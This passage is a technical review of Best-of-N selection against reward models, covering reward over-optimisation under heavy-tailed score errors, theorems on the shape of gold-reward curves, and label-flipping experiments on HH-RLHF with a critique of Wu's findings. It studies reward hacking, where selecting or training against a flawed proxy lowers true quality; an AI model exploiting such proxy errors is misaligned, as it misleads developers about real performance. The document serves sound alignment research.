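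Khalaf and colleagues built a similar fault into an experiment. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, and made the proxy equal to the gold reward except among the highest scores, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower gold reward. They compared BoN with Soft Best-of-N, which samples one of the N responses with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). Raising λ from near zero to a very large value moves the choice from nearly random to ordinary BoN. When the fault affected only the top 5% of responses, Soft Best-of-N with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more gold reward than BoN once N reached about 50.

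### How rare large errors set the limit

The score can be wrong at the top of the ranking even if no one built that fault in. Gui and colleagues model the score as the gold reward plus an independent error, with the gold reward confined to a fixed range. A very high score can then come from a good response or a large error, and which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

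For example, suppose half the responses are correct, with a gold reward of 1, and half are incorrect, with a gold reward of 0. A correct response scores s when its error is s − 1, and an incorrect response scores s when its error is s. The odds that a response with score s is correct are therefore p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the probability density of the errors. The table gives the resulting probabilities for four kinds of error. The Laplace distribution's tails shrink exponentially, and Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution.

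| Error | Correct at score 2 | Correct at score 5 | Correct at score 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 55% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 if correct and 2 if incorrect | 67% | 1.5% | nearly 0% |

With normal errors, each extra unit of error reduces the likelihood by a larger factor than the last. Incorrect responses need one more unit of error than correct ones to reach the same score, so they become ever rarer among the highest scores. With Laplace errors, the extra unit reduces the likelihood by the same factor however large the error already is. With Student's t errors, an error of 20 is almost as likely as an error of 19, so a score of 20 is weak evidence of quality. In the last row, incorrect responses have more variable scores than correct ones,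 so they account for nearly all the extreme scores.

As N grows, BoN selects responses with higher scores, and their expected gold reward approaches a limit that depends on the type of error in the scores. Gui and colleagues prove that with normal errors, the gold reward keeps rising towards the best possible value, though very slowly. With Laplace errors, it rises to a plateau above the random baseline. With heavy-tailed errors, such as Student's t, it eventually returns to the baseline. When the errors are normal but their spread depends on response quality, it approaches the gold reward of the responses with the most variable scores, which is below the baseline if those are the worst responses.

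In the Student's t example, accuracy starts at 50% and peaks at about 73% at N = 11. It then falls to about 66% at N = 100, 58% at N = 1,000 and 52% at N = 100,000. The peak comes earlier when the errors are more extreme. Gui and colleagues put the best N at 5 with 1 degree of freedom and at 22 to 24 with 5 degrees of freedom.

They also ran simulations with N up to 512 and correlations between proxy and gold reward from 0.5 to 0.95. With normal errors, gold reward rose throughout as N increased, and with Laplace errors it never clearly declined. With Student's t errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, it eventually declined at every correlation. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the baseline. When the worst responses had the most variable scores, BoN did worse than random selection in some cases, and one scorer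 that failed this way had a ranking accuracy of 82.8%. On real responses, Gui's team found such failures at the top of the ranking only in code generation.

As N grows, even a small share of heavy-tailed errors eventually brings the average gold reward back to the baseline. If one score in 10,000 has such an error and the rest have normal errors, the heavy-tailed errors can change the average gold reward by at most 0.64% of its range at N = 64. They become important only when N is in the thousands.

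Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had earlier reached similar conclusions for a rule that picks at random among all responses scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward returns to its starting level if the error is independent of the true reward and has much heavier tails than the true reward. If the error has very light tails and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit. Laplace errors don't meet the conditions of either theorem, but Gui and colleagues cover them. Their limits are finite because they assume that gold reward has a maximum.

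Kwa and colleagues are best known for a related result about training. Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalise its KL divergence from the base policy. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high scores from it with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true reward. A KL penalty therefore can't guarantee a good outcome.

Even if the error has light tails, true reward can stop improving as N grows when the error depends on quality. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and only responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have any error. That error is normal with a variance of 4. The scores are right on average at every level of quality, but nearly all the very high scores belong to mediocre responses, so true reward levels off. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as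 0, but the correct limit is 1, because the better of these mediocre responses need less error to reach a high score. If the error had the same distribution for all responses, true reward would grow without limit.

Dependence between errors and quality may explain why gold reward fell after a peak in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think this is the most likely reason, although they don't rule out heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models. When they used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, the scores looked roughly normal, with no sign of heavy tails. But the distribution of scores isn't enough to identify the cause. In the last row of the table above, the scores have light tails, and BoN still ends up choosing almost only incorrect responses.

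None of these theorems links a flip rate to a type of score error, because flipped labels affect scores only through training. But the theorems do help in interpreting an experiment with corrupted labels. If BoN at N = 256 does no better than a random pick, the scores may be unrelated to quality, or they may be useful at small N and fail at 256 because of rare large errors. Testing N = 4 and N = 16 as well can distinguish these cases, since useful scores should produce a gain there.

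### How many times the gold curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that would make it much easier to choose N. They say that for any bounded gold reward, the gold curve either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. They also say that the slope of Q at the two ends of the proxy's ranking determines which of their four types a curve belongs to.

| Type of curve | Slope of Q at the bottom | Slope of Q at the top |
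|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | zero or positive | zero or positive |
| Reward hacking (rises, then falls) | positive | negative |
| Reward grokking (falls, then rises) | negative | positive |
| Immediate decline | zero or negative | zero or negative |

If the gold curve has only one peak, finding it is straightforward. The HedgeTune procedure takes a sample of responses with both proxy and gold rewards and solves for the N at which the curve stops rising. For the proxy with the worthless top 1%, the solution is about 9.5, between the two values of N that tie for best.

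However, the theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose gold reward is 0 in the bottom half of the ranking, 1 between positions 0.5 and 0.9, 0 between 0.9 and 0.99, and 1 above that. The average gold reward of BoN is then 0.41 at N = 1, 0.63 at N = 3, 0.29 at N = 25 and 0.92 at N = 256. This curve turns twice, and would still do so if the jumps were smoothed slightly. The proof relies on another theorem, which limits how many times an average can change sign. That theorem applies to a fixed function, but the function Khalaf and colleagues use changes with N.

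Gui and colleagues prove in general that the gold curve can't change direction more often than Q does. So if Q rises and then falls, the gold curve has at most one turning point, and the first N at which another sample brings no improvement is the best N overall. An average over many prompts may have several turning points even if each prompt has only one, because Q can peak at different positions for easy and hard prompts.

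The slopes at the two ends can also be misleading. The proxy with the worthless top 1% has a slope of 1 at the bottom and 0 at the top, so it would fall under monotonic improvement in the table, but it does worse than random selection from N = 69 onward.

### Whether Best-of-N is a poor rule

If BoN can go wrong at large N, a different way of using the same scores might do better. Two recent papers, both co-authored by Adam Block, appear to reach different conclusions about this.

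*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far the average gold reward of BoN falls short of that of a better target policy. The bound has two parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, because more samples make it more likely that a good response is among them. The second is √N · ε, where ε is the root-mean-square error of the scores on ordinary responses from the base policy. This part grows with N because BoN can make a wrongly scored response up to N times as likely as under the base policy.

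The best N balances these two parts. If the base policy produces good responses often enough, the shortfall at that N is about ε^(2/3), ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with about ε for the best possible method. With ε = 0.001, that is 0.01 for BoN and 0.001 for the best method. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases, no choice of N does better than this. BoN does match the best possible rate if the ratio of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability under the base policy never exceeds a fixed limit, but they expect that limit to be very large in general.

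Inference-Time Pessimism, an alternative to best-of-N, picks a response at random using weights based on the scores, instead of always returning the top response. Responses below a cutoff score get zero weight, and each response above it gets a weight proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A separate setting, β, controls how cautious the method is. N only determines how accurately the method carries out this rule, so its guarantee doesn't get worse as N increases.

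*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion under different assumptions. It measures the win rate, the probability that the selected response is better than a random response from the base policy, with ties counting as half a win. By this standard, BoN with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

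| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average gold reward | High win rate |
| Error of the reward model | Mean squared error of its scores | Share of pairs it orders wrongly |
| Distance of the target policy from the base policy | How many times likelier the target policy makes its own responses, on average | How much of the target policy's probability exceeds M times the base policy's |
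| BoN with the best N | Can be suboptimal | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |

The difference between win rate and average gold reward is clearest when a few responses are far better than the rest. Suppose 1% of responses have a gold reward of 100, and the others are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A proxy that ranks the ordinary responses perfectly but puts the outstanding ones below them all still orders 98% of pairs correctly. At N = 64, BoN beats a random response 97.5% of the time, but its average gold reward is only 0.98, compared with 1.50 for a random pick. Huang's proof that BoN is suboptimal relies on rare responses that have a large effect on average gold reward but hardly affect the win rate.

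Which measure is better depends on what the gold reward means. Sriraman and Block argue that when people only compare pairs of responses, the size of a gold reward is somewhat artificial, and that win rate is closer to how developers train and test reward models. Their argument is reasonable for chat or creative writing, but weaker where a rare excellent answer is worth much more than an ordinary one. When every answer is either correct or incorrect, the choice of measure makes no difference, because the win rate is then ½ plus half the gain in accuracy.

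According to both papers, BoN can fail when N is too large, and measuring win rate doesn't prevent this. For the proxy with the worthless top 1%, the win rate falls below 50% at N = 69, the same N at which the average gold reward falls below the baseline. Sriraman and Block therefore propose drawing N responses and picking one at random from the top 1/M of them. For that proxy, picking from the top tenth gives an average gold reward of about 0.85 at any large N, compared with 0.81 for BoN at its best. Inference-Time Pessimism would give about 0.84 if the scores equalled the positions and the cutoff were 0.8.

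The dispute concerns how quickly selection approaches the ideal as reward models become more accurate, so it has little bearing on badly corrupted labels. Sriraman and Block prove that the win rate the proxy predicts differs from the real one by at most N times the share of pairs that the proxy orders wrongly. Win rates can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once it reaches 1. That happens at N = 10 if the proxy orders 10% of pairs wrongly, and at N = 2 for a coin-toss scorer, which orders half of them wrongly.

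*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) finds in theory and experiments that Soft Best-of-N reduces over-optimisation, especially when the proxy is poor. But it can't help when the scores hold no information. If Q is flat, any rule that chooses responses only by their scores does as well on average as choosing at random, whether it picks the top response or a random one from the top tenth.

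A rule that uses other information can do better. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider Inference-Time Pessimism too conservative in practice because it discourages unusual responses whether they are good or bad. Their method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and applies a penalty to a response's score when the prediction is poor. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. Selecting by the penalty alone, without the reward model's scores, gave 80.3% at N = 512, so most of the improvement at that N came from avoiding unusual responses.

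## The experiment that swapped up to half of the training labels

The finding that BoN can do no better than chance while its scores keep rising comes from an experiment in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions*. The experiment accompanied a study in which people mostly failed to notice that the experimenter had replaced the response they chose with the one they rejected. If switched choices can enter preference data that easily, it matters how many a reward model can tolerate. Wu concludes that selection brings no benefit once half the labels are swapped, and that the usual accuracy check barely detects the damage at lower swap rates. Most of the result at 50% follows from theory. The claim about accuracy is more interesting but holds up less well.

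### Fifty-six reward models

Wu made copies of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and flipped a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in each, leaving one copy unchanged. In two more copies, Wu flipped 30% of the labels but chose the pairs by reward margin, taking those with the largest margins in one copy and the smallest in the other.

Wu then trained reward models on all seven copies, starting from two networks. DeBERTa-v3-base has 86 million parameters and is designed to analyse text, while Gemma-2-2B has 2 billion and is designed to generate it. Wu used five random seeds per copy for DeBERTa and three for Gemma, which produced 56 reward models. Each model went through its training data once, so each flipped label appeared only once and the model had little chance to memorise it. Wu tested all 56 on the same 8,552 held-out pairs, whose labels were not flipped.

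The BoN test used 200 prompts with 64 candidate responses each. A reward model trained without added flips supplied the gold reward.

"Clean" labels in this experiment are the original labels, with no flips added by Wu. Wu estimates that 10–15% of them were wrong, which seems low for a dataset on which Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time. Wu also describes the new flips as additive to the original errors, but by the formula given earlier, flipping 30% of labels when 12.5% are already wrong gives a total flip rate of 35%, not 42.5%.

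### Zero gain at a 50% flip rate

The selection gain fell from +0.335 with clean labels to about zero at a 50% flip rate. The average top score each proxy assigned necessarily rose with N.

The zero gain at 50% was also close to inevitable, because labels with a random half flipped contain no information about the original preferences. A clear gain would have been surprising and would have suggested that the original labels were leaking into training. The 50% condition is best read as a control, which the experiment passed. It also provides a little evidence that the noise-trained model's accidental preferences, whatever they were, made little difference in this test.

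The test was not precise enough to distinguish a small gain or loss from zero. A perfect selector gains about 2.34 standard deviations at N = 64 when gold rewards are normally distributed, so the clean gain of 0.335 would correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 0.14. The mean gold reward of the selected responses over 200 prompts would then have a standard error of about 0.01. The test could easily miss a true gain or loss of 0.02, which is 6% of the clean gain.

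The experiment measures what happens between flip rates of 0% and 50%, but Wu tested no rate between 30% and 50%. DeBERTa's pairwise accuracy fell by 4.5 points over the first 30% of flips and by another 12.9 points between 30% and 50%, so most of the decline happened in the untested range. By the rough count given earlier, the labels also lose most of their remaining value there. The gain might disappear at 40%, at 45% or only at 50%, and we can't tell which from the data. Training runs at 35%, 40% and 45% would narrow it down, at least for this dataset.

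### The clean model as its own judge

In the clean condition, the proxy and the gold standard are the same reward model, so BoN returns the response with the highest gold reward by definition. The gain of +0.335 is therefore the most that any selector could achieve with these candidates, and it does not measure how good the clean reward model is.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measures recovery, which is the gain over random selection divided by the gain from perfect selection. A recovery of 0% is no better than random, and 100% is perfect. Wu's clean model has a recovery of 100% by construction. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and found a recovery of only 21.0% against a separate set of reference scores. GPT-5 picked the best response for 31.6% of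 the prompts, compared with about 25% for random selection.

GPT-5 is not a trained reward model, and it used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of pairs tied. On pairs where neither GPT-5 nor the reference had a tie, they agreed 67.6% of the time, about as often as Wu's clean DeBERTa models agreed with human labels. In the normal model described earlier, an accuracy of 67% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, and therefore to half the gain of perfect selection. If people judged the responses that Wu's clean model selected, instead of the model judging them itself, the gain would probably be far below the ceiling, though errors in the human labels make the model's true accuracy hard to determine.

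Using the clean model as gold also hides over-optimisation. When the proxy and gold reward models are identical, the gold reward cannot fall while the proxy reward rises. The corrupted proxies could in principle reveal such a fall, but they were trained on the same prompts and responses as the gold model and may share its errors. If the clean model overrates long answers, a corrupted one may well overrate them too, and the test would then count longer answers as better ones.

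In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 network, each with a different share of its labels flipped. They used each model in turn as the gold judge for the other nine, with N up to 1,280. The gold reward hardly ever fell as N grew when the judge was the model trained without flips, but it fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies when the judge was a model trained with 15% flips. The proxies were almost the same in both cases, so the difference came from the judge. The decline doesn't prove a loss by human standards, because neither judge is a person and the one trained with flipped labels is presumably the worse of the two. But Wu used the kind of judge under which Wen and colleagues saw almost no over-optimisation, so the absence of a fall in Wu's curves is only weak evidence that none occurred.

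### Margins that halve

Wu's main measure of damage is the average reward margin on the test pairs. It fell to half its clean value at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. To find these points, Wu fitted a curve to each seed's results and averaged the estimates:

m(s) = m₀ / (1 + e^(k(s − s₅₀)))

Here s is the flip rate, m₀ is the clean margin, k sets the steepness and s₅₀ is the flip rate at which the margin halves. The curve is a convenient approximation. At s = 0 it gives slightly less than m₀, and at s = 0.5 it still gives a positive margin, although uninformative labels should produce an average margin of zero. Gemma's halving point falls between the tested flip rates of 30% and 50%, so its estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

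DeBERTa's result is about what theory predicts. With unlimited labels, the ideal margin halves at a flip rate of 8% for a pair with p = 0.99 and at 22% for a pair with p = 0.8. For a pair on which annotators are almost evenly split, it halves at 25%, the highest rate possible for any pair. The larger model, Gemma, kept more than half of its margin at 30%, which this shrinkage alone can't explain. Wu suggests that capacity makes reward models more robust, but allows that larger ones might also learn subtler surface habits that mask the damage. The two networks also differ in design and original training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

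Halving the margin also doesn't necessarily halve the selection gain, because BoN uses only the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is always optimal for BoN, however narrow its margins.

Margins matter more when developers use the reward model to train a language model. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the language model is likely to write. In one of their experiments, a perfectly accurate reward model with closely spaced scores improved the true reward more slowly than one that ordered only 66% of the language model's own responses correctly but spread its scores widely. A uniform halving of the margins would still be harmless there, because they put all the reward models on the same scale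 before training, which cancels any change that affects every score equally.

Wu's effect sizes suggest that much of the change was this kind of uniform scaling. For each test pair, Wu took the difference between the clean and the corrupted model's margins, then divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. The result was 0.36 at a 10% flip rate, 0.42 at 20%, 0.44 at 30% and 0.45 at 50%, so it barely differs between a slightly worse reward model and a useless one. This would happen if flips mostly multiply all margins by a common factor, because the average difference and the standard deviation would then grow together and their ratio would stay the same.

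Smaller margins can make a reward model better calibrated. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared the win probabilities that reward models predicted with how often the favoured response actually won. On UltraFeedback, the average gap between the two was 0.183 without added flips and 0.086 with 30% of the labels flipped. The models trained without added flips were overconfident, and the flips happened to correct some of that. Wu's models similarly lost confidence. The share of test pairs that they ordered correctly with high confidence fell from 39.0% with clean labels to almost zero with half of the labels swapped, while the share ordered wrongly with high confidence did not rise.

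### How much of the damage accuracy shows

Wu writes that pairwise accuracy stays virtually unchanged while the reward signal halves. This is a fair description of DeBERTa at the halving point, 16.3% flips, where accuracy was down by somewhere between 0.9 and 2.5 points. It fits less well at higher flip rates. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so only the accuracy above 50% is useful. If the models trained with 50% flips were at chance, as assumed in the last column below, clean accuracy would be about 67%.

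| Added flips | Accuracy lost, in points | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 5% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 14% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 26% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 100% |

Losing a quarter of everything the model had learned is not a negligible change, although "4.5 points" makes it sound like one.

An earlier study by Shen and colleagues also measured accuracy from zero rather than from the 50% expected by chance. They flipped 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF and reported how much of its peak accuracy each reward model kept. They describe the datasets they tested as fairly robust to flips. But if clean accuracy on HH-RLHF was about 67%, as with DeBERTa, any drop is a much larger share of the model's advantage over chance than of its total accuracy.

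| Starting network | Accuracy kept at 30% flips | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-350m | 88.6% | 55% |
| TinyLlama-1B | 90.1% | 61% |
| Llama2-7B | 78.9% | 17% |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 92.7% | 71% |

Random guessing would score 50%, which is about 75% of a clean accuracy of 67%, so Llama2-7B was close to chance. With a clean accuracy of 72%, it would have kept about 31% of its advantage over chance. The results also fit poorly with the idea that larger models tolerate more corruption, since Llama2-7B has more than three times as many parameters as Gemma-2-2B and lost the most accuracy. The chat version lost the least, but its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF.

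*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded preferences, found a milder decline with another kind of corruption, replacing labels with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomised, and to 53.2% with all of them randomised. The drop at 25% is about 11% of the advantage over chance. Randomising a quarter of ordinary two-way labels is equivalent to flipping 12.5% of them, and Wu's losses at flip rates of 10% and 20% fall on either side of the 11% loss.

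Accuracy measures how well a proxy orders responses, and BoN uses that order. Across 90 combinations of proxy and gold model, Wen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between a proxy's accuracy and how well BoN did with it. The relationship is useful but loose, and proxies with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different results.

Wu's data also allow a rough estimate of how well selection should have worked at lower flip rates. Models trained with 10% and 30% flips ordered 11.3% and 20.4% of the test pairs differently from the clean baseline. In the normal model, those rates correspond to correlations of 0.94 and 0.80 with the clean scores. Measured by the clean model's scores, BoN would then keep about 94% and 80% of its gain, a much smaller loss than the collapse in margins suggests.

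But the same calculation fails at 50%. The models disagreed with the clean baseline on 43.7% of the pairs, with a spread of only 1.5 points, so they agreed with it more often than chance. That implies a correlation of about 0.20 and a selection gain of about 0.07, but the BoN test showed almost no gain. The held-out pairs may be a poor guide to how the models rank 64 candidates for one prompt. The agreement is also odd, because models trained with independently chosen random halves of the labels swapped should favour the clean order no more often than the reverse. If all the seeds shared one randomly chosen half, they would have learned from the same chance pattern, and a consistent lean toward the clean order would be less surprising.

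Whether accuracy gives enough warning in practice depends on the labels used for checking. With 8,552 test pairs, measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so a drop of 0.9 points is hard to see and one of 4.5 points is obvious, provided the clean accuracy is known. Likewise, an average margin of 0.4 can't be judged large or small without a baseline.

Wu kept the test labels unflipped, which real developers often can't do. Random flips at rate s in the test labels would further shrink the measured advantage over chance, multiplying it by 1 − 2s. At a 30% flip rate, a true accuracy of 62.9% would measure as 55.2%, making the problem easier to notice. Corruption is harder to detect from accuracy when the errors follow a pattern that appears in both the training and test labels, because a model that has learned the pattern gets credit for it.

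### Flipping close pairs or clear pairs

All the results so far come from random flips, but people are more likely to make mistakes on some pairs than on others. Wu's targeted conditions test whether that matters, with the flip rate fixed at 30%. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins did far more harm than flipping those with the largest. If that holds generally, the flip rate alone is a poor guide to how badly a dataset will perform, and the mistakes people make most easily also do the most harm.

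Wu's result is puzzling because simple theory predicts the opposite. Labels on close pairs contain little information, so reversing them should do little harm. If margins follow a normal curve centred on zero, the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, in either direction, account for 58% of the total size of all margins, and the 30% with the smallest account for only 7%. Reversing the labels on the clear pairs would therefore reverse most of the evidence, while reversing those on the close pairs would change little of it.

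Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) also found contrary evidence in the same dataset, HH-RLHF. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, they trained ten reward models on the dataset and averaged the models' margins for each training pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models favoured the response the annotator had rejected even though they had trained on that label. GPT-4 mostly agreed with the models. In a validation set ranked the same way, it agreed with the human label on only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest.

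Wang and colleagues then divided the training data into ten groups by margin and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two performed at about chance. When they flipped the labels in the two lowest groups and trained again, accuracy improved.

These results are hard to reconcile with Wu's under either definition of a small margin. If the lowest 30% includes negative margins, most of the pairs Wu flipped were of the kind that Wang and colleagues found it helps to flip. If it means margins close to zero in either direction, Wang and colleagues' models learned almost nothing from those pairs, so flipping them should do little harm. One difference is that Wang and colleagues trained on each group separately, whereas Wu mixed the flipped pairs with the other 70% of the data. A network might learn to treat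 flipped clear-cut pairs, such as requests for someone's home address, as a special case without changing its other preferences, but it would then get such pairs wrong in the test set, where they also occur.

Noise that falls mainly on near-ties also did little damage in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), which trains on judgments of which of two preferences is stronger. Its simulated annotators make more mistakes when the two preferences are similar in strength, which the paper describes as more realistic than uniform noise. The parallel is loose because those labels compare preferences, not responses. Wu's result with targeted flips is too isolated to support a general rule about close pairs until someone repeats the experiment with a different dataset and an independent measure of margin.

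### A preference for length in a model trained on noise

Reward models often favour long responses, and Wu's clean model did too. Across the 17,104 responses in the test set, the ordinary correlation between its scores and response length was 0.16. The correlation rose to 0.22 at flip rates of 10% and 20%, and to 0.29 at 30%. At 50% it fell to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores with the order of the lengths, was highest, at 0.39.

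Wu attributes the drop in the ordinary correlation to the scores being compressed towards zero. Compression alone can't cause the drop, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change a correlation. A few extreme scores or a curved relationship could cause it. The rank correlation is more relevant to BoN than the ordinary correlation.

Wu overstates the effect of length in concluding that a model trained on pure noise produces "scores ordered by length, not random scores." Assuming a bivariate normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score means that the longer of two responses gets the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if length made no difference. Length clearly influences the scores, but most of their variation comes from something else.

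The correlation also mixes responses to different prompts, whereas BoN compares only responses to the same one. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores came from differences between prompts. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 within prompts. A reward model could give higher scores to questions that call for long answers without preferring the longer of two answers to the same question. Calculating the correlation separately for each prompt would show whether Wu's noise-trained model would make BoN favour longer responses.

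It is unsurprising that such a model has some preference about length, because length affects much of what a language network computes about a text, and even arbitrary weights in the final layer are likely to produce scores that vary with it. By the symmetry argument given earlier, whether the model prefers long or short responses should be a matter of chance. A preference for long responses would, however, have given the 50% model a slight advantage in Wu's BoN test, since the clean model that served as judge also favoured them. Multiplying the two correlations, 0.39 and 0.16, gives about 0.06. If they held within prompts, length alone would produce a gain of roughly 0.02, which is about the smallest that 200 prompts could detect.

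### Tests that detect the corruption

Wu also shows that statistical tests can detect the flips even at 10%, when accuracy has fallen by less than a point. McNemar's test compares two models on the same pairs and counts only the pairs that exactly one model gets right. At a 10% flip rate, a clean and a corrupted DeBERTa model ordered about 966 of the 8,552 test pairs differently. If the models were equally good, each would be right on about half of them. A 0.9-point difference in accuracy means a split of around 522 to 444, which gives a test statistic of 6.1, above the usual threshold of 3.84. Wu compared each of the five clean models with each of the five corrupted ones. The test found a difference in 64% of comparisons at a 10% flip rate, and in all of them from 20% upward.

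The more sensitive method comes from *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020). It tests whether two sources of pairwise comparisons, such as two seasons of a football league, have the same win probabilities for each contest. Wu treated each test pair as a contest and each trained model as one observation of that contest's result, with five clean models as one source and five corrupted models as the other. The test statistic has an expected value of zero when the win probabilities are the same. It was 97 at a 10% flip rate, 327 at 20%, 616 at 30% and 1,989 at 50%, and randomly reshuffling the models almost never produced values that large.

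This test needs several models from each source. Two models trained on identical labels with different seeds also disagree about some pairs, so comparing one model trained on clean labels with one trained on corrupted labels can't show whether a disagreement comes from the labels or from chance. Rastogi and colleagues prove that with only one observation of each pairwise comparison from each source, no test can work without further assumptions. Assuming that the compared items follow a consistent ranking can make up for the lack of repeats, but this helps little when the test pairs have no responses in common.

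Both methods also need reward models trained on clean labels, which a developer who doubts a dataset may not have. The methods could help compare a new batch of labels with an older, trusted one, though the test by Rastogi and colleagues would also detect a difference if the new labels were better. McNemar's test indicates which model is more accurate, but only as far as the test labels are correct. A developer can instead measure the selection gain directly, without a clean reward model, by collecting trusted judgements of BoN-selected and randomly chosen responses on a few hundred prompts.

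## Other experiments with flipped labels and a known gold reward

Wu's BoN test stopped at N = 64, and the judge was a reward model trained on the same pairs as the proxies. Other researchers have tested N in the thousands by replacing the human annotators with a large reward model. This model scores both responses in a pair and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers train a smaller proxy on these labels and use the large model's scores as the gold reward. They add any label errors themselves, so they know exactly how many labels are wrong.

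### Over-optimisation with perfect labels

Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022, with a gold model of 6 billion parameters and proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion. They generated 100,000 comparisons, held back 10% for testing, and always labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. Even though every label was correct, the gold reward rose and then fell as N grew, so over-optimisation doesn't require corrupted labels.

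They summarised the gold curve for BoN with a formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the base policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and β sets how soon the climb reverses. The gain peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). It falls back to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence.

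KL grows only with the logarithm of N, so the gain takes a very large number of samples to fall back to zero. If the peak is at N = 16, where KL is 1.84 nats, the gain reaches zero at 7.34 nats, or N of about 4,200. If the peak is at N = 64, the gain reaches zero at about N = 890,000. On this curve, an over-optimised choice is worse than the best available one but usually still better than a random pick. Wu's models trained with half the labels flipped had almost no gain to begin with, which corresponds to α and β both near zero.

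Gao's team settled on the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested it up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because these had near-chance accuracy and did not follow the trend. The formula therefore describes reward models that have learned something. The excluded proxies were probably the experiment's closest match to a reward model trained on useless labels.

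With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Gao and colleagues were less sure that this threshold is the same for large and small models, because some of OpenAI's other results contradicted that. Training for four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one pass, while four times as many comparisons gave a much better score. If flips act mainly by reducing the number of useful labels, training longer on the same labels is unlikely to make up for them.

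### Flipping a quarter of the labels

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with open models and added label errors. Their base policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter model from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for simulating human feedback. They trained proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 46,000 pairs, with either perfect labels or 25% of the labels wrong. They chose 25% because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

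With perfect labels, over-optimisation was hard to see even with N as high as 12,500. With 25% of the labels flipped, BoN with a single proxy still improved the gold reward at first, but the reward peaked and then fell within the tested range of N, as in Gao's experiment.

Gao's team found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to selection, whatever their size and training data. If this relationship were reliable, a developer could use the held-out loss to predict how far to trust BoN. Coste and colleagues found a counterexample among five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. Selection did not over-optimise the proxy with the highest loss, but it did over-optimise others with lower losses.

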